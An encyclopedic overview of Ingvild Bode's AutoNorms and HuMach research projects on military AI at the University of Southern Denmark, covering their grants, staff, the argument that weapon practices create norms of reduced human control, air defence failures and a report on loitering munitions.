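# HuMach and AutoNorms: two projects on military AI led by Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark

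## The two projects, their people and their host

AutoNorms and HuMach are two research projects on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, leads both at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies in Odense. In AutoNorms, Bode and her colleagues study how the design and use of weapons with autonomous functions change international norms on the use of force. A norm here is a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. In HuMach, short for "Human-Machine Interaction", they study how working with AI systems changes people's capacity to decide and act in war.

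AutoNorms began in August 2020 and HuMach in August 2024. Between those dates, the team started AutoPractices, a shorter offshoot of AutoNorms in which it turned its findings into advice for governments, engineers and soldiers.

### Autonomous weapons, loops and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Tom Watts submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, compares two official versions. The United States Department of Defense includes any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The British Ministry of Defence, in a doctrine it has since withdrawn, reserved the label "fully autonomous" for machines that understand "higher-level intent"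 and choose a course of action without human oversight. Watts objected that no machine might ever meet that standard, and that the British definition differed from those of many other states.

The Phalanx, a gun system that defends British naval vessels against missiles, has an automatic mode in which it can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without immediate human supervision. Under the American wording, that looks like an autonomous weapon. The British ministry called it "automated", and nobody would say it understands intent. So whether autonomous weapons have existed for decades or are still to come depends partly on the definition. Bode (2020), in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, wrote that member states of the United Nations already used more than 130 systems that can track targets autonomously. That figure is not a count of autonomous weapon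 systems as defined above, because a system that can track a target can't necessarily attack it.

When a weapon has a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each use of force. With a human *on the loop*, a person supervises and can veto an attack, but the weapon does not need approval. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the attack.

Watts gives the Switchblade 300 as an example of the first arrangement. It is an American loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target and fly into it to explode. It weighs about 2.5 kilograms and fits in a soldier's backpack. According to its manufacturer, AeroVironment, the operator must approve every strike and can call one off if, say, a civilian enters the area. Company officials have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If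 they are right, a person remains in the loop because of how people choose to build and use the weapon, not because of a technical limit.

At the other end is a case from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts suggested in March 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions there could attack without any data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, contests this. Watts, who has catalogued loitering munitions and air defence systems from public material, found that it is generally impossible to verify the operator's role in authorising a strike, and therefore to say whether a particular system is an autonomous weapon.

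The loop vocabulary also doesn't describe how well the person in the loop can judge. Supervisors of air defence systems are in the loop, but Bode said in an interview for Ruigrok's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026) that they sometimes have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target.

An AI decision support system is software that sorts data, makes predictions or recommends actions for people who make military decisions. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only tools for military targeting tasks. A program that ranks possible targets for a commander is decision support, while a drone that selects a target and strikes it is an autonomous weapon, because it applies the force itself. AutoNorms started with weapons, while HuMach covers military decision-making more broadly.

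### Four grants

Bode has led four funded projects in this field. The Center for War Studies gives the dates for the first two on its staff page *Ingvild Bode*, and those for the others in *AutoPractices* (2024) and *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024).

| Project | Funder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons and International Norms | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust | February 2018 – July 2021 |
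| AutoNorms | European Research Council, Starting Grant, EUR 1,499,759 | August 2020 – July 2025 |
| AutoPractices | European Research Council, Proof of Concept grant | 1 June 2024 – 31 December 2025 |
| HuMach | Independent Research Fund Denmark, Sapere Aude grant, DKK 5.8 million | 1 August 2024 – 31 July 2028 |

The Rowntree project dates from Bode's years at the University of Kent in England. In 2018 she also published an article with Hendrik Huelss, "Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms", whose title is close to AutoNorms' research question.

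She was still at Kent when she won the AutoNorms grant, which she had applied for jointly with the Danish university. The university's *European grant for political scientist* describes it as the first European Research Council grant to any department in the Faculty of Business and Social Sciences. The announcement gives the amount as DKK 1.1 million, about a tenth of the real figure, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The table uses the research council's own figure, as given by Ruigrok.

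Bode's staff page gives July 2025 as the end date of AutoNorms, which makes the project five years long. That date is consistent with the latest periodic report in *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. The report covers the period up to 31 January 2025, by which time the team had published eighteen journal articles and a book and expected to deliver more.

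AutoPractices had a grant from the council's scheme for following up research it has already funded. The project's main product, the toolkit containing the definition of decision support given above, was published in January 2026, just after the grant ended.

A Danish Sapere Aude ("dare to know") starting grant of DKK 5.8 million funds HuMach for four years. These grants fund talented younger researchers to build their own groups, and Bode was one of 39 recipients in 2023. *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode* (Jørgensen, 2023) announced the award on 30 November 2023. At the usual rate of about 7.46 kroner to the euro, the grant is worth roughly EUR 780,000, about half of what AutoNorms had for five years.

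Sources differ on when HuMach started. The project page gives 1 August 2024, while Bode's staff page gives August 2025. The earlier date is better supported, because the University of Southern Denmark also gave it when advertising a HuMach post in 2024. The later date falls directly after the end of AutoNorms, so it may mark when staff moved from one project's payroll to the other's, but this is a guess.

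On these dates, AutoNorms, AutoPractices and HuMach overlapped from August 2024 to July 2025, so it is risky to assign a piece of work to one of them by its year or subject. CORDIS lists a 2024 review of AI in military decision support systems, by Anna Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, among the publications of AutoNorms, although its subject seems to fit HuMach.

### Who worked on what

Bode held a postdoctoral fellowship in Tokyo from 2013 to 2015 and taught at Kent from 2015 to 2020, according to her profile at The Conversation. She moved to Odense as an associate professor and is now a full professor and the Center's director. In *Ingvild Bode*, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) lists her as one of its fellows and as one of the experts on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands financed.

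The AutoNorms team had six members in October 2023, according to the Center for War Studies' *AutoNorms* (2023). Its membership changed over the five years, and several members specialised in one of the countries under study.

Anna Nadibaidze is the clearest link between the two projects. The Center for War Studies' *Anna Nadibaidze* lists her as a researcher on AutoNorms for the whole project. She wrote her doctoral thesis as part of it from 2021 to 2024, on why states pursue AI, with Russia as the case. She is now a postdoctoral researcher on HuMach, in a post that runs from August 2025 to July 2028. The Balsillie School's *Anna Nadibaidze* announces her stay in Canada as a visiting scholar from September to November 2026, during which she planned to develop a framework for assessing the risks of AI in military targeting decisions. It still lists her research under AutoNorms and AutoPractices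 as well as HuMach, more than a year after the AutoNorms grant ended.

Hendrik Huelss, Bode's co-author from 2018, was senior researcher on AutoNorms from August 2020 to July 2023, according to the Center for War Studies' page *Hendrik Huelss*. He and Bode published the book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* in 2022. He remains in Odense as an associate professor at the Center, and the AutoPractices toolkit lists him as an associated senior researcher of AutoNorms.

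Two members of the team worked mainly on China. Guangyu Qiao-Franco wrote with Bode on how Chinese actors handle human-machine interaction in weapons. She is an assistant professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands and, according to the university's *Dr G. Qiao-Franco (Guangyu)*, an honorary senior researcher with AutoNorms. Qiaochu Zhang completed her doctorate at Manchester in 2024 and joined AutoNorms as a postdoctoral researcher. She is now a Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence, where she continues to study China's role in the global governance of AI.

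Bode supervised Watts's doctorate at Kent, on American military assistance in the "war on terror", from 2015 to 2019. He was an associate researcher on AutoNorms from September 2020 to September 2022 and then took up a fellowship at Royal Holloway, University of London. His best-known work with Bode is a report on air defence systems, published in 2021 while he was on the project, and a report on loitering munitions, published in 2023 after he had left. By January 2026 he was working with Bode again as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center. The toolkit's note on him does not link the post to a project, so it is unclear whether he belongs to HuMach.

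All six also belonged to the AutoPractices team. Three others joined from outside: Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI); Shimona Mohan of UNIDIR, who took part in a personal capacity; and Ariel Conn, a consultant and teacher of computing ethics.

HuMach's core team is harder to identify beyond Bode and Nadibaidze. In 2024 the University of Southern Denmark advertised a two-year postdoctoral fellowship on the project, starting in January 2025. The fellow would study how far human-machine interaction figures in the "responsible AI" agenda, the non-binding principles and policies by which some states say they will govern military AI. The study was to cover the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and the fellowship included a research stay at SIPRI. Nadibaidze's HuMach dates begin seven months after the fellowship's start date and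 run well past its two years, so hers may be a different position.

HuMach has four external partners. Denise Garcia is a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, and Vincent Boulanin works at SIPRI. Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University and Anisa Heritage of the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the British Army trains its officers, take part in a personal capacity. SIPRI was also a partner in AutoPractices, and Garcia was among the 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields whom the AutoPractices team consulted for its toolkit.

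### The Center for War Studies

The Center for War Studies dates from 2012 and brings together researchers in politics, law, history and culture. It says it aims to shape thinking about the past, present and future of war, and to help people manage or prevent war. It does academic research, trains younger scholars, and holds conferences and briefings where researchers meet officials and other practitioners. The University of Southern Denmark's international politics section runs the Center and is part of Bode's department, Political Science and Public Management.

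Military AI is only one part of the Center's research. The Center divides its work into four streams, on institutions, practices, technology and cultural representations of war. AI fits most obviously under technology, but AutoNorms is about practices as much as technology, and its researchers have also written on films and video games. A historian or lawyer at the Center may not work on AI at all. The subject is prominent because the director works on it and has brought in three substantial grants for it since 2020.

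Bode is the principal investigator on all three. Members of the Center also publish on military AI without her. For example, Watts and Ølgaard (2026), in *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, urge researchers to pay more attention to the decision support systems that armies use in present conflicts, and not only to "killer robots". Daniel Møller Ølgaard works at the Danish armed forces' institute for military technology.

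The SDU Metaverse Lab, elsewhere in the university, also works on military AI. It is developing war games for military training in which AI adjusts the scenario and the enemy's behaviour to the trainee in real time, and it is looking for partners in the defence sector. David Melhart is the lab's contact for this work. Bode's teams instead study how military AI systems affect the people who use them and the rules of war.

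## The AutoNorms argument that practices make norms

AutoNorms starts from the idea that states can create a norm by keeping up a practice for long enough, without ever debating the norm. A practice is a patterned way of doing something in a particular social setting, such as designing a weapon, training its crew or operating it. A norm in this sense doesn't have to be good. Bode told Ruigrok that slavery was once a norm because people regarded it as normal and appropriate.

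### Norms from debate and norms from practice

Scholars of international relations have mostly looked for norms in public settings. In the classic account, campaigners or diplomats present a behaviour as a problem and try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. If they succeed, states write the standard into a treaty or declaration and come under pressure to comply. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, objected that this account puts deliberation ahead of practice. Later scholars studied how states dispute norms through their actions, but they mostly chose actions that outsiders could observe, according to Bode and Huelss (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*.

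Much military practice takes place where outsiders can't watch, and Bode (2023) argues in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that norms emerge there too. Engineers, trainers and operators repeat certain ways of working until these seem normal, and can then come to see them as right. Public debate may begin much later and then has to deal with understandings that already exist. For example, armies used anti-personnel landmines widely from the Second World War, but states began to discuss them publicly only in the 1970s and agreed on a treaty banning them in 1997.

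Humanitarian and human rights law already apply to new weapons, but Bode and Huelss consider this law so ambiguous that states can disagree widely about what it permits. Arsenault (2022), in *Book Review*, notes that Bode and Huelss's 2022 book describes deliberate efforts by some states to promote vague rules on autonomous weapons.

### The argument about human control

Applied to weapons, the argument runs as follows:

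1. States used weapons with automated targeting for decades before they began to debate autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014.
2. By designing these weapons, training crews for them and operating them, states settled in practice what part a person should play.
3. That part is small. Operators often lack the time, information or understanding to judge a target for themselves.
4. States came to treat this small part as normal and appropriate, so a norm of reduced human control emerged without any debate about it.

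*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces how air defence became automated. In the Second World War, naval gunners tracked aircraft by hand, using gunsights that corrected their aim. Faster aircraft and missiles then cut the time they had to respond. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, navies looked for quicker defences, and by 1980 the Soviet AK-630M and the American Phalanx were in service. Modernised versions of both are still in use.

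Designers influence the operator's role before anyone uses the weapon, because they decide which sensor readings count as a target. With narrow criteria the weapon will miss some real threats, and with wide ones it will fire on things that aren't threats. Choosing an acceptable error rate is therefore a moral decision as well as a technical one, and the public rarely hears about it. Instructors then teach operators how far to trust the machine, and commanders decide when to switch on its automatic mode.

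Bode also found that once the UN debate began, states ignored these practices, distanced the debate from them or acknowledged them positively, rather than examining them critically. States that distanced the debate argued that existing weapons have human operators and so are a separate matter from autonomous weapons. Others, according to the project report on CORDIS, presented existing practices as "best practices".

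These responses affect what armed forces do next. Bode and Huelss expect public approval to entrench a practice, because the people who carry it out can cite that approval. Criticism is more likely to change it, particularly if states follow up with binding rules and ways to verify compliance. Even a treaty may leave two incompatible sets of practices in place. Some states have joined the 2021 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, while others keep such weapons and rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970.

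### What air defence operators can judge

The main evidence for a reduced human role comes from air defence. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated: eleven short-range systems that serve as a last line of defence, eleven that protect a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded how quickly each system could respond and how many targets it could handle, as rough indicators of how much a person could contribute. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once.

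At these speeds, the difference between approving an attack and vetoing one can disappear. An operator may formally have to approve a target, but with just seconds to respond, they have only a brief chance to object.

Response times give little information about what operators actually do, so Bode and Watts also examined five failures, two of which involved the American Patriot system.

| Aircraft shot down | System | Deaths | Time to decide |
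|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on the USS Vincennes | 290 | About four minutes |
| British Tornado, March 2003, and US Navy F-18, April 2003 | Patriot | 3 in total | About one minute for the Tornado |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds |

In the last case, an Iranian crew near Tehran had ten seconds to decide. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier, and commanders had repeatedly warned air defence crews that cruise missiles were on their way. The Tor-M1 is a vehicle with its own short-range radar and is typically not connected to the wider air defence network. The operator tried to get authorisation to fire, but the message did not go through.

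In ten seconds, an operator can read a target's speed and altitude from the screen and perhaps check for a transponder signal. That might have been enough to identify the airliner, because it was flying at an ordinary speed and height in a civilian corridor. But the operator hardly had time to compare the radar picture with civilian air traffic or get a second opinion. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, since an airliner does not fit the software's profile of a cruise missile, so the case is better evidence about time pressure than about automation.

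The Patriot cases fit the argument best. The system's software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The system also sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training. By then the US Army trusted the automatic mode so much that it had reduced its crews' training and experience. It knew from exercises that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and that the friend-or-foe check was unreliable, but it had not made these weaknesses clear to operators.

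Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement and to miss its mistakes. Patriot crews developed it partly because the army had trained them to trust the software. Their job made it worse, because people who mostly monitor a machine have too little to do while it works and too much when it fails, and they lose the practice they would need to take over. Staff at the US Army Research Laboratory later found "blind faith in technology" in how the army had fielded and operated the Patriot.

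The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake. The Aegis display showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, which probably contributed to the confusion. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and concluded that the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

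An operator thus has to know when to trust the system. Bode and Watts set three conditions for this. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. They conclude that air defence crews often can't meet these conditions and so have only nominal control, because the person present can't really judge the target.

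### Four contexts, six countries

Air defence covers only part of what AutoNorms set out to study. In the 2020 research design, Bode planned to follow practices in four contexts. The military context includes doctrine and weapons programmes. The transnational political context is mainly the UN debate and the campaigns around it. The dual-use context covers civilian technologies with military uses, such as self-driving cars, and the conflicts they cause, such as Google employees' protests against their company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The popular imagination context covers films, fiction and media images, which may influence which uses of robots people consider appropriate.

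Bode first chose China, Japan, Russia and the United States, because they had invested most in military AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries. The team later added France and India.

The original plan combined a database of weapons, interviews, participant observation, analysis of images and surveys of public attitudes. In practice, the team has relied heavily on access to diplomats and on published material. Its members observe UN meetings, talk to officials on the sidelines and attend expert meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also read manufacturers' brochures and press releases, and compare military systems with better-documented civilian ones that use similar technology. They can't observe military exercises in Russia or China.

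In findings reported on CORDIS by January 2025, the team traced Russia's position at the UN to the pursuit of status. It found that China's position ambiguously reflects the views of various groups in Chinese society. Bode said in an interview with Ruigrok that China at first supported a treaty banning some weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have left out much of what states already do. The team also found that the American position draws on stories about AI from popular culture. Watts and Bode examined one of these stories, the *Terminator* films, in an article listed on CORDIS.

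All three findings concern why governments take the public positions they do in Geneva. They show that these positions have origins outside the negotiations, which supports the decision to study several contexts. But they don't show that the way soldiers use weapons created a norm. The evidence from air defence is much more relevant to that claim.

### Does a routine amount to a norm?

States' most direct answer is that a person remains in charge. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise every release of weapons, even with the Phalanx. That is compatible with the Phalanx's automatic mode only if switching the mode on counts as authorising whatever the gun then shoots at. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. Bode and Watts quote John Hawley,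 a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, as saying that a "warm body" at the controls can be enough to comply.

Newer policies leave the same gap. In a 2025 piece for HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, Bode observed that various international initiatives had come to recognise human control as a principle. But the official texts quoted in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* call for "appropriate" levels of control or judgement. If governments don't specify what is appropriate, designers and commanders will have to decide for themselves, as Bode's theory predicts.

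Jason Highley, a US Navy commander, criticised the 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* in a review for Air University Press. The book uses the same five failures, and Highley argues that human error was the root cause of all of them. If so, they may strengthen the case for more automation. He also objects that Bode and Huelss ignore the far more numerous successes. In his view, people do control these systems, because they program them, choose when to switch on the automatic mode and can switch it off.

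Bode and Watts anticipated the point about human error in 2021, arguing that blaming the operator hides the failures of those who designed the system, trained the crew and gave them only seconds to decide. This is a good answer for the Patriot, where the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the army had taught the crew to trust it. It is weaker for the Vincennes, where the crew was wrong about the airliner's altitude even though the display showed it correctly. Flight 17 is weak evidence either way, because nobody has established how much the Buk's crew left to the machine.

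The successes do not establish human control, because a system that usually hits the right target may still give its operator no real chance to judge. Highley's point about programming is stronger, since people can exercise control before a battle as well as during it. Bode and Watts accept that limits set in advance help, but give priority to control at the moment of attack. The wide criteria for anti-radiation missiles illustrate why, since people had set them in advance and they still did not help the crew recognise a Tornado.

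Secrecy also limits the evidence. Bode and Watts admit that much of the technical information is not public, that manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do, and that they themselves generally don't know the rules of engagement, the orders that determine when a crew may fire. They therefore describe their catalogue as indicative. Even when a brochure shows that a system has an automatic mode, it doesn't show how often crews use it. Investigations after accidents reveal much more about the operator's role, but accidents are unusual. The published evidence can establish that operators sometimes have only nominal control, but not how often this happens.

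The hardest step in the argument is getting from what armed forces regularly do to what they think is appropriate. A crew may rely on automation because missiles are fast and it has no alternative, without believing that force should be used this way. International lawyers have a similar problem with customary law, and they ask for separate evidence that states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Bode and Huelss distinguish what is normal from what is right, but leave open how one becomes the other. They also say that researchers usually can't separate the two in practice.

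Militaries' reactions to failure are one test of the argument, and the results are mixed. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After the Patriot incidents, crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before engaging a target. These changes suggest that both services saw a problem, but they dealt with particular faults and kept adding automation. Bode and Watts therefore infer that states have tacitly accepted the operator's reduced role.

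Public statements are better evidence of what people find acceptable, and a telling one comes from opponents of autonomous weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that systems such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain within the bounds of meaningful human control. So even some of the strictest critics had come to regard a supervisor with a brief veto as sufficient, much as Bode's theory would suggest. But they gave as reasons that these systems work in fairly controlled environments, target munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. That points to a narrower norm than the one Bode describes. People may accept a few seconds of supervision when a missile is heading for a ship, but still reject it for a weapon that searches for targets.

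## The loitering munitions report and the quality of human control

Bode and Watts followed their work on air defence with *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), which examines how much control operators have over what loitering munitions hit. Air defence systems shoot at whatever comes towards them, usually aircraft and missiles, whereas loitering munitions search for targets, which may be people.

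AutoNorms and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust paid for the research, and a Leverhulme Trust fellowship paid for Watts's revisions. The Center for War Studies published the report in collaboration with Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons law. Bode and Watts took several definitions from Article 36's papers. Their report is advocacy as well as research, since they end by urging states to agree a treaty.

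### How a loitering munition finds its target

A loitering munition has features of both a missile and a drone. A homing missile has little time or space to search for a target, but a loitering munition can circle until one appears. Unlike a drone such as the American Reaper, which fires missiles and flies home, it can attack only once. It can also be much cheaper. Bode and Watts put the likely price of a Switchblade 300 at around $50,000, compared with $32 million for some versions of the Reaper.

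If software is to find the target, it needs a *target profile*, a pattern of sensor data that stands for the kind of thing the user wants to hit. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars, works like this:

1. The crew chooses an area and loads the radar frequencies to look for.
2. The Harpy flies to the area by itself and circles. It can stay in the air for nine hours.
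3. If it picks up a signal that matches the profile, it dives at the source.
4. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off and resumes circling.

Many experts consider the Harpy an autonomous weapon system because nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks. It is unclear whether any army has used it in this way.

A profile only approximates the intended target. It works fairly well for air defence radars, which have distinctive signals and rarely belong to civilians. People are much harder to profile, because a sensor can detect a human shape or body heat but not whether the person is a combatant. It is unlawful to attack even a soldier who has surrendered.

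### Two dimensions of control, and one weapon

Bode and Watts assess control along two dimensions. The *situational* dimension concerns where and when force is used, and therefore how large an area the weapon can cover and for how long. The *decision-making* dimension concerns how well the operator can judge a particular attack. Both come from earlier work by SIPRI, the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That work also included a *technological* dimension, which covers limits built into the weapon, such as the targets it can recognise. Bode and Watts largely leave this out because there is too little public information about it. This is a significant gap, since Highley's best objection to the air defence research was that people exercise control when they program a weapon.

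The report's main evidence on the situational dimension is the weapons' range and endurance. These figures vary widely for some of the weapons in its case studies.

| System | War | Maximum range | Maximum endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Libya | 10 km | 30 minutes |
| Harop (Israel) | Nagorno-Karabakh | 200 km | 9 hours |
| Orbiter 1K (Israel) | Nagorno-Karabakh | 100 km | 2.5 hours |
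| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Ukraine | 40 km | 40 minutes |
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | Ukraine | 10 km | 15 minutes |

The Lancet-3, for example, has a range of 40 kilometres, which gives it a potential search area of about 5,000 square kilometres. It could in principle hit anything in that area that matches its target profile. During a 40-minute flight, soldiers may leave a building and civilians may enter it. But these figures are upper limits, because the Lancet uses part of its 40 minutes to reach the search area and its camera can't watch the whole area at once.

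On the decision-making dimension, the Lancet's operator can inspect the target on video before the attack. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, also describes it as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". If the operator finds and selects the target on the video, they know where the warhead will land, so the 5,000 square kilometres hardly matter. If the software finds the target and the operator merely confirms it, control depends on how much time the operator has and how well they can check the target. If the Lancet attacks without confirmation, the operator has only set the limits of the search. Bode and Watts could not establish which happens in practice.

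Range and endurance therefore reduce control only to the extent that nobody checks the target later. Loitering can also improve control, because an operator can wait for civilians to leave. Bode and Watts acknowledge this argument but reply that with such weapons, targeting decisions are still more general and the place of attack is less certain. Their reply is convincing for the Harpy, but much less so for a munition whose operator has a clear picture and time to study it.

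### The catalogue

The report draws on a public catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, which Watts and Bode (2023) published as *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. Eight are Israeli and four are American. Two each come from China, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey, and one each from Australia, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. At least 16 states had acquired munitions from this list.

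Watts and Bode wanted to cover established manufacturers, newer ones such as those in Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. They also included a few that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used heavily against Ukraine, partly because it flies to preset coordinates instead of loitering. Because the selection was deliberate, the catalogue's proportions don't necessarily hold for loitering munitions in general. For comparison, Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* mentions a dataset by the analyst Dan Gettinger of more than 200 one-way attack drones, a broader class that includes loitering munitions.

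The information comes from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, news reports, earlier catalogues and open-source intelligence on social media. Where possible, Watts and Bode started with the manufacturers and ministries.

| Feature | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
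| Apparently has target recognition software | At least 8 |
| Linked to AI | 2 (Kargu-2 and Lancet-3) |

Most manufacturers said that a human remained in the loop, and a majority of the systems reportedly let the operator call off an attack. The navigation result is the least informative about control over force, because a munition can steer itself to a place without choosing what to attack there. The figures for warheads and urban use matter more, because the earliest loitering munitions were designed to attack radars, while many newer ones are small enough for infantry to carry and can kill people in cities.

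The report contains two numerical slips, neither of which affects its main findings. It counts eight munitions designed mainly for use against armour and thirteen for use against people, but lists nine and twelve. It also gives a maximum range of 50 kilometres for these two groups, although they include the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker, for which it lists ranges of 100 kilometres.

### Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

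The UN panel's allegation about the Kargu-2 in Libya takes up one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. The panel did not state outright that a Kargu-2 had attacked in autonomous mode or that one had killed anyone.

Bode and Watts compared what the manufacturer, STM, published before and after the allegation. In 2018 STM called the Kargu-2 an "autonomous" attack drone and advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Afterwards it said that an operator carried out every strike and that the drone used autonomy only for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its description of the weapon rather than the weapon itself.

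In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions first against Armenian radars and missile launchers, and later also against artillery, supply lines and assembled soldiers. It reportedly flew old biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences, and when the defenders switched on their radars to track the planes, Harop loitering munitions homed in on the signals. Records of Armenian losses generally don't show which munition was used in each strike or what its operator decided.

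Both sides in Ukraine have used loitering munitions more widely. In March 2022 a Russian KUB-BLA packed with metal balls came down in Podil, a central district of Kyiv, and set a roof on fire. Its operators can enter coordinates or, apparently, load an image for it to search for. It is unclear whether anyone checks an image match before the munition attacks. English-language media often reported that the KUB recognised targets with AI. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a fact sheet from the manufacturer's parent group that does not mention the KUB.

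In these cases, armies used loitering munitions against a growing range of targets, including people, and used them in a city. None of the cases includes a confirmed attack in which the weapon chose its own target.

### Three concerns and a proposed treaty

Bode and Watts have three main concerns: uncertainty about how much control operators have, the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas, and their potential for indiscriminate or wide-area effects. The evidence for the second is the strongest because it includes warheads and wreckage as well as advertising.

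The argument about wide-area effects is weaker. Bode and Watts compare loitering munitions to inaccurate explosive weapons because nobody knows at launch exactly where the warhead will land. But an artillery crew can't redirect an ordinary shell in flight, whereas the operator of a loitering munition may be able to choose the target after launch or abort the attack. The comparison works only if the munition attacks without the operator being able to intervene in this way. They also note that the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, which ignite a cloud of fuel and have a larger blast. These weigh at most 1.3 and 3 kilograms respectively, so they are dangerous to people nearby but don't affect a wide area as heavy bombs do.

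They recommend a legally binding treaty under which states would:

- keep a person in direct, real-time control of each targeting decision;
- limit how far and how long the weapons can operate;
- keep autonomous weapon systems out of populated areas;
- ban target profiles that represent people;
- ban machine learning and other unpredictable AI in targeting;
- publish more about how operators control these weapons.

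The ban on machine learning is the most far-reaching. A program that learns from examples may fail in surroundings unlike those in its training data, and its operators may not understand why it chose a target. The ban is a reasonable precaution, but the catalogue provides little direct support for it, because it links only two systems to AI and records no harm caused by a learning algorithm.

In a summary of the report for a Red Cross blog, Bode and Watts wrote that states at the UN were moving towards a similar approach, which would prohibit weapons that can operate without human control and regulate the others. Progress was slow because the forum decides by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest.

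### Which findings hold up

The evidence has the same limits as in the air defence research, including unreliable marketing and unknown rules of engagement. Manufacturers may also understate autonomy when the UN takes an interest. A munition's ability to attack by itself doesn't prove that anyone has used it that way. Bode and Watts had neither used these weapons nor observed tests.

The finding about targets holds despite these problems. A company has reasons to call its software "autonomous", but much less reason to falsely claim that a weapon has a fragmentation warhead, and investigators have found such warheads in Ukraine. The finding that outsiders can't verify the operator's role also holds, because the gaps in the evidence support it.

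Manufacturers' statements are also good evidence of what they think the public will accept. After the UN report, STM apparently decided to stop advertising its weapon as autonomous. This complicates the AutoNorms argument, because it suggests that a norm requiring human approval was still strong enough in 2021 to embarrass a company. But the norm may have changed only what the company said, without changing the practice.

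The claim that loitering munitions have already reduced human control is harder to support. Bode and Watts word it cautiously, but they don't measure control before and after the weapons arrived. Whether control has fallen also depends on what the weapons are compared with. An infantry soldier with a live video feed may know more about a target than a mortar crew firing at coordinates, but a soldier who lets the software choose the target knows less. Bode and Watts show that control is uncertain and that the technology could reduce it, but not how often it has.

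### Autonomous targeting in 2025 and 2026

Ukrainian officials were already talking about removing the operator when Bode and Watts finished the report. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, called this "a logical and inevitable next step" in January 2023. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said Ukraine had not done this "yet", although the report also quotes him as saying in 2022 that Ukraine already conducted fully robotic operations.

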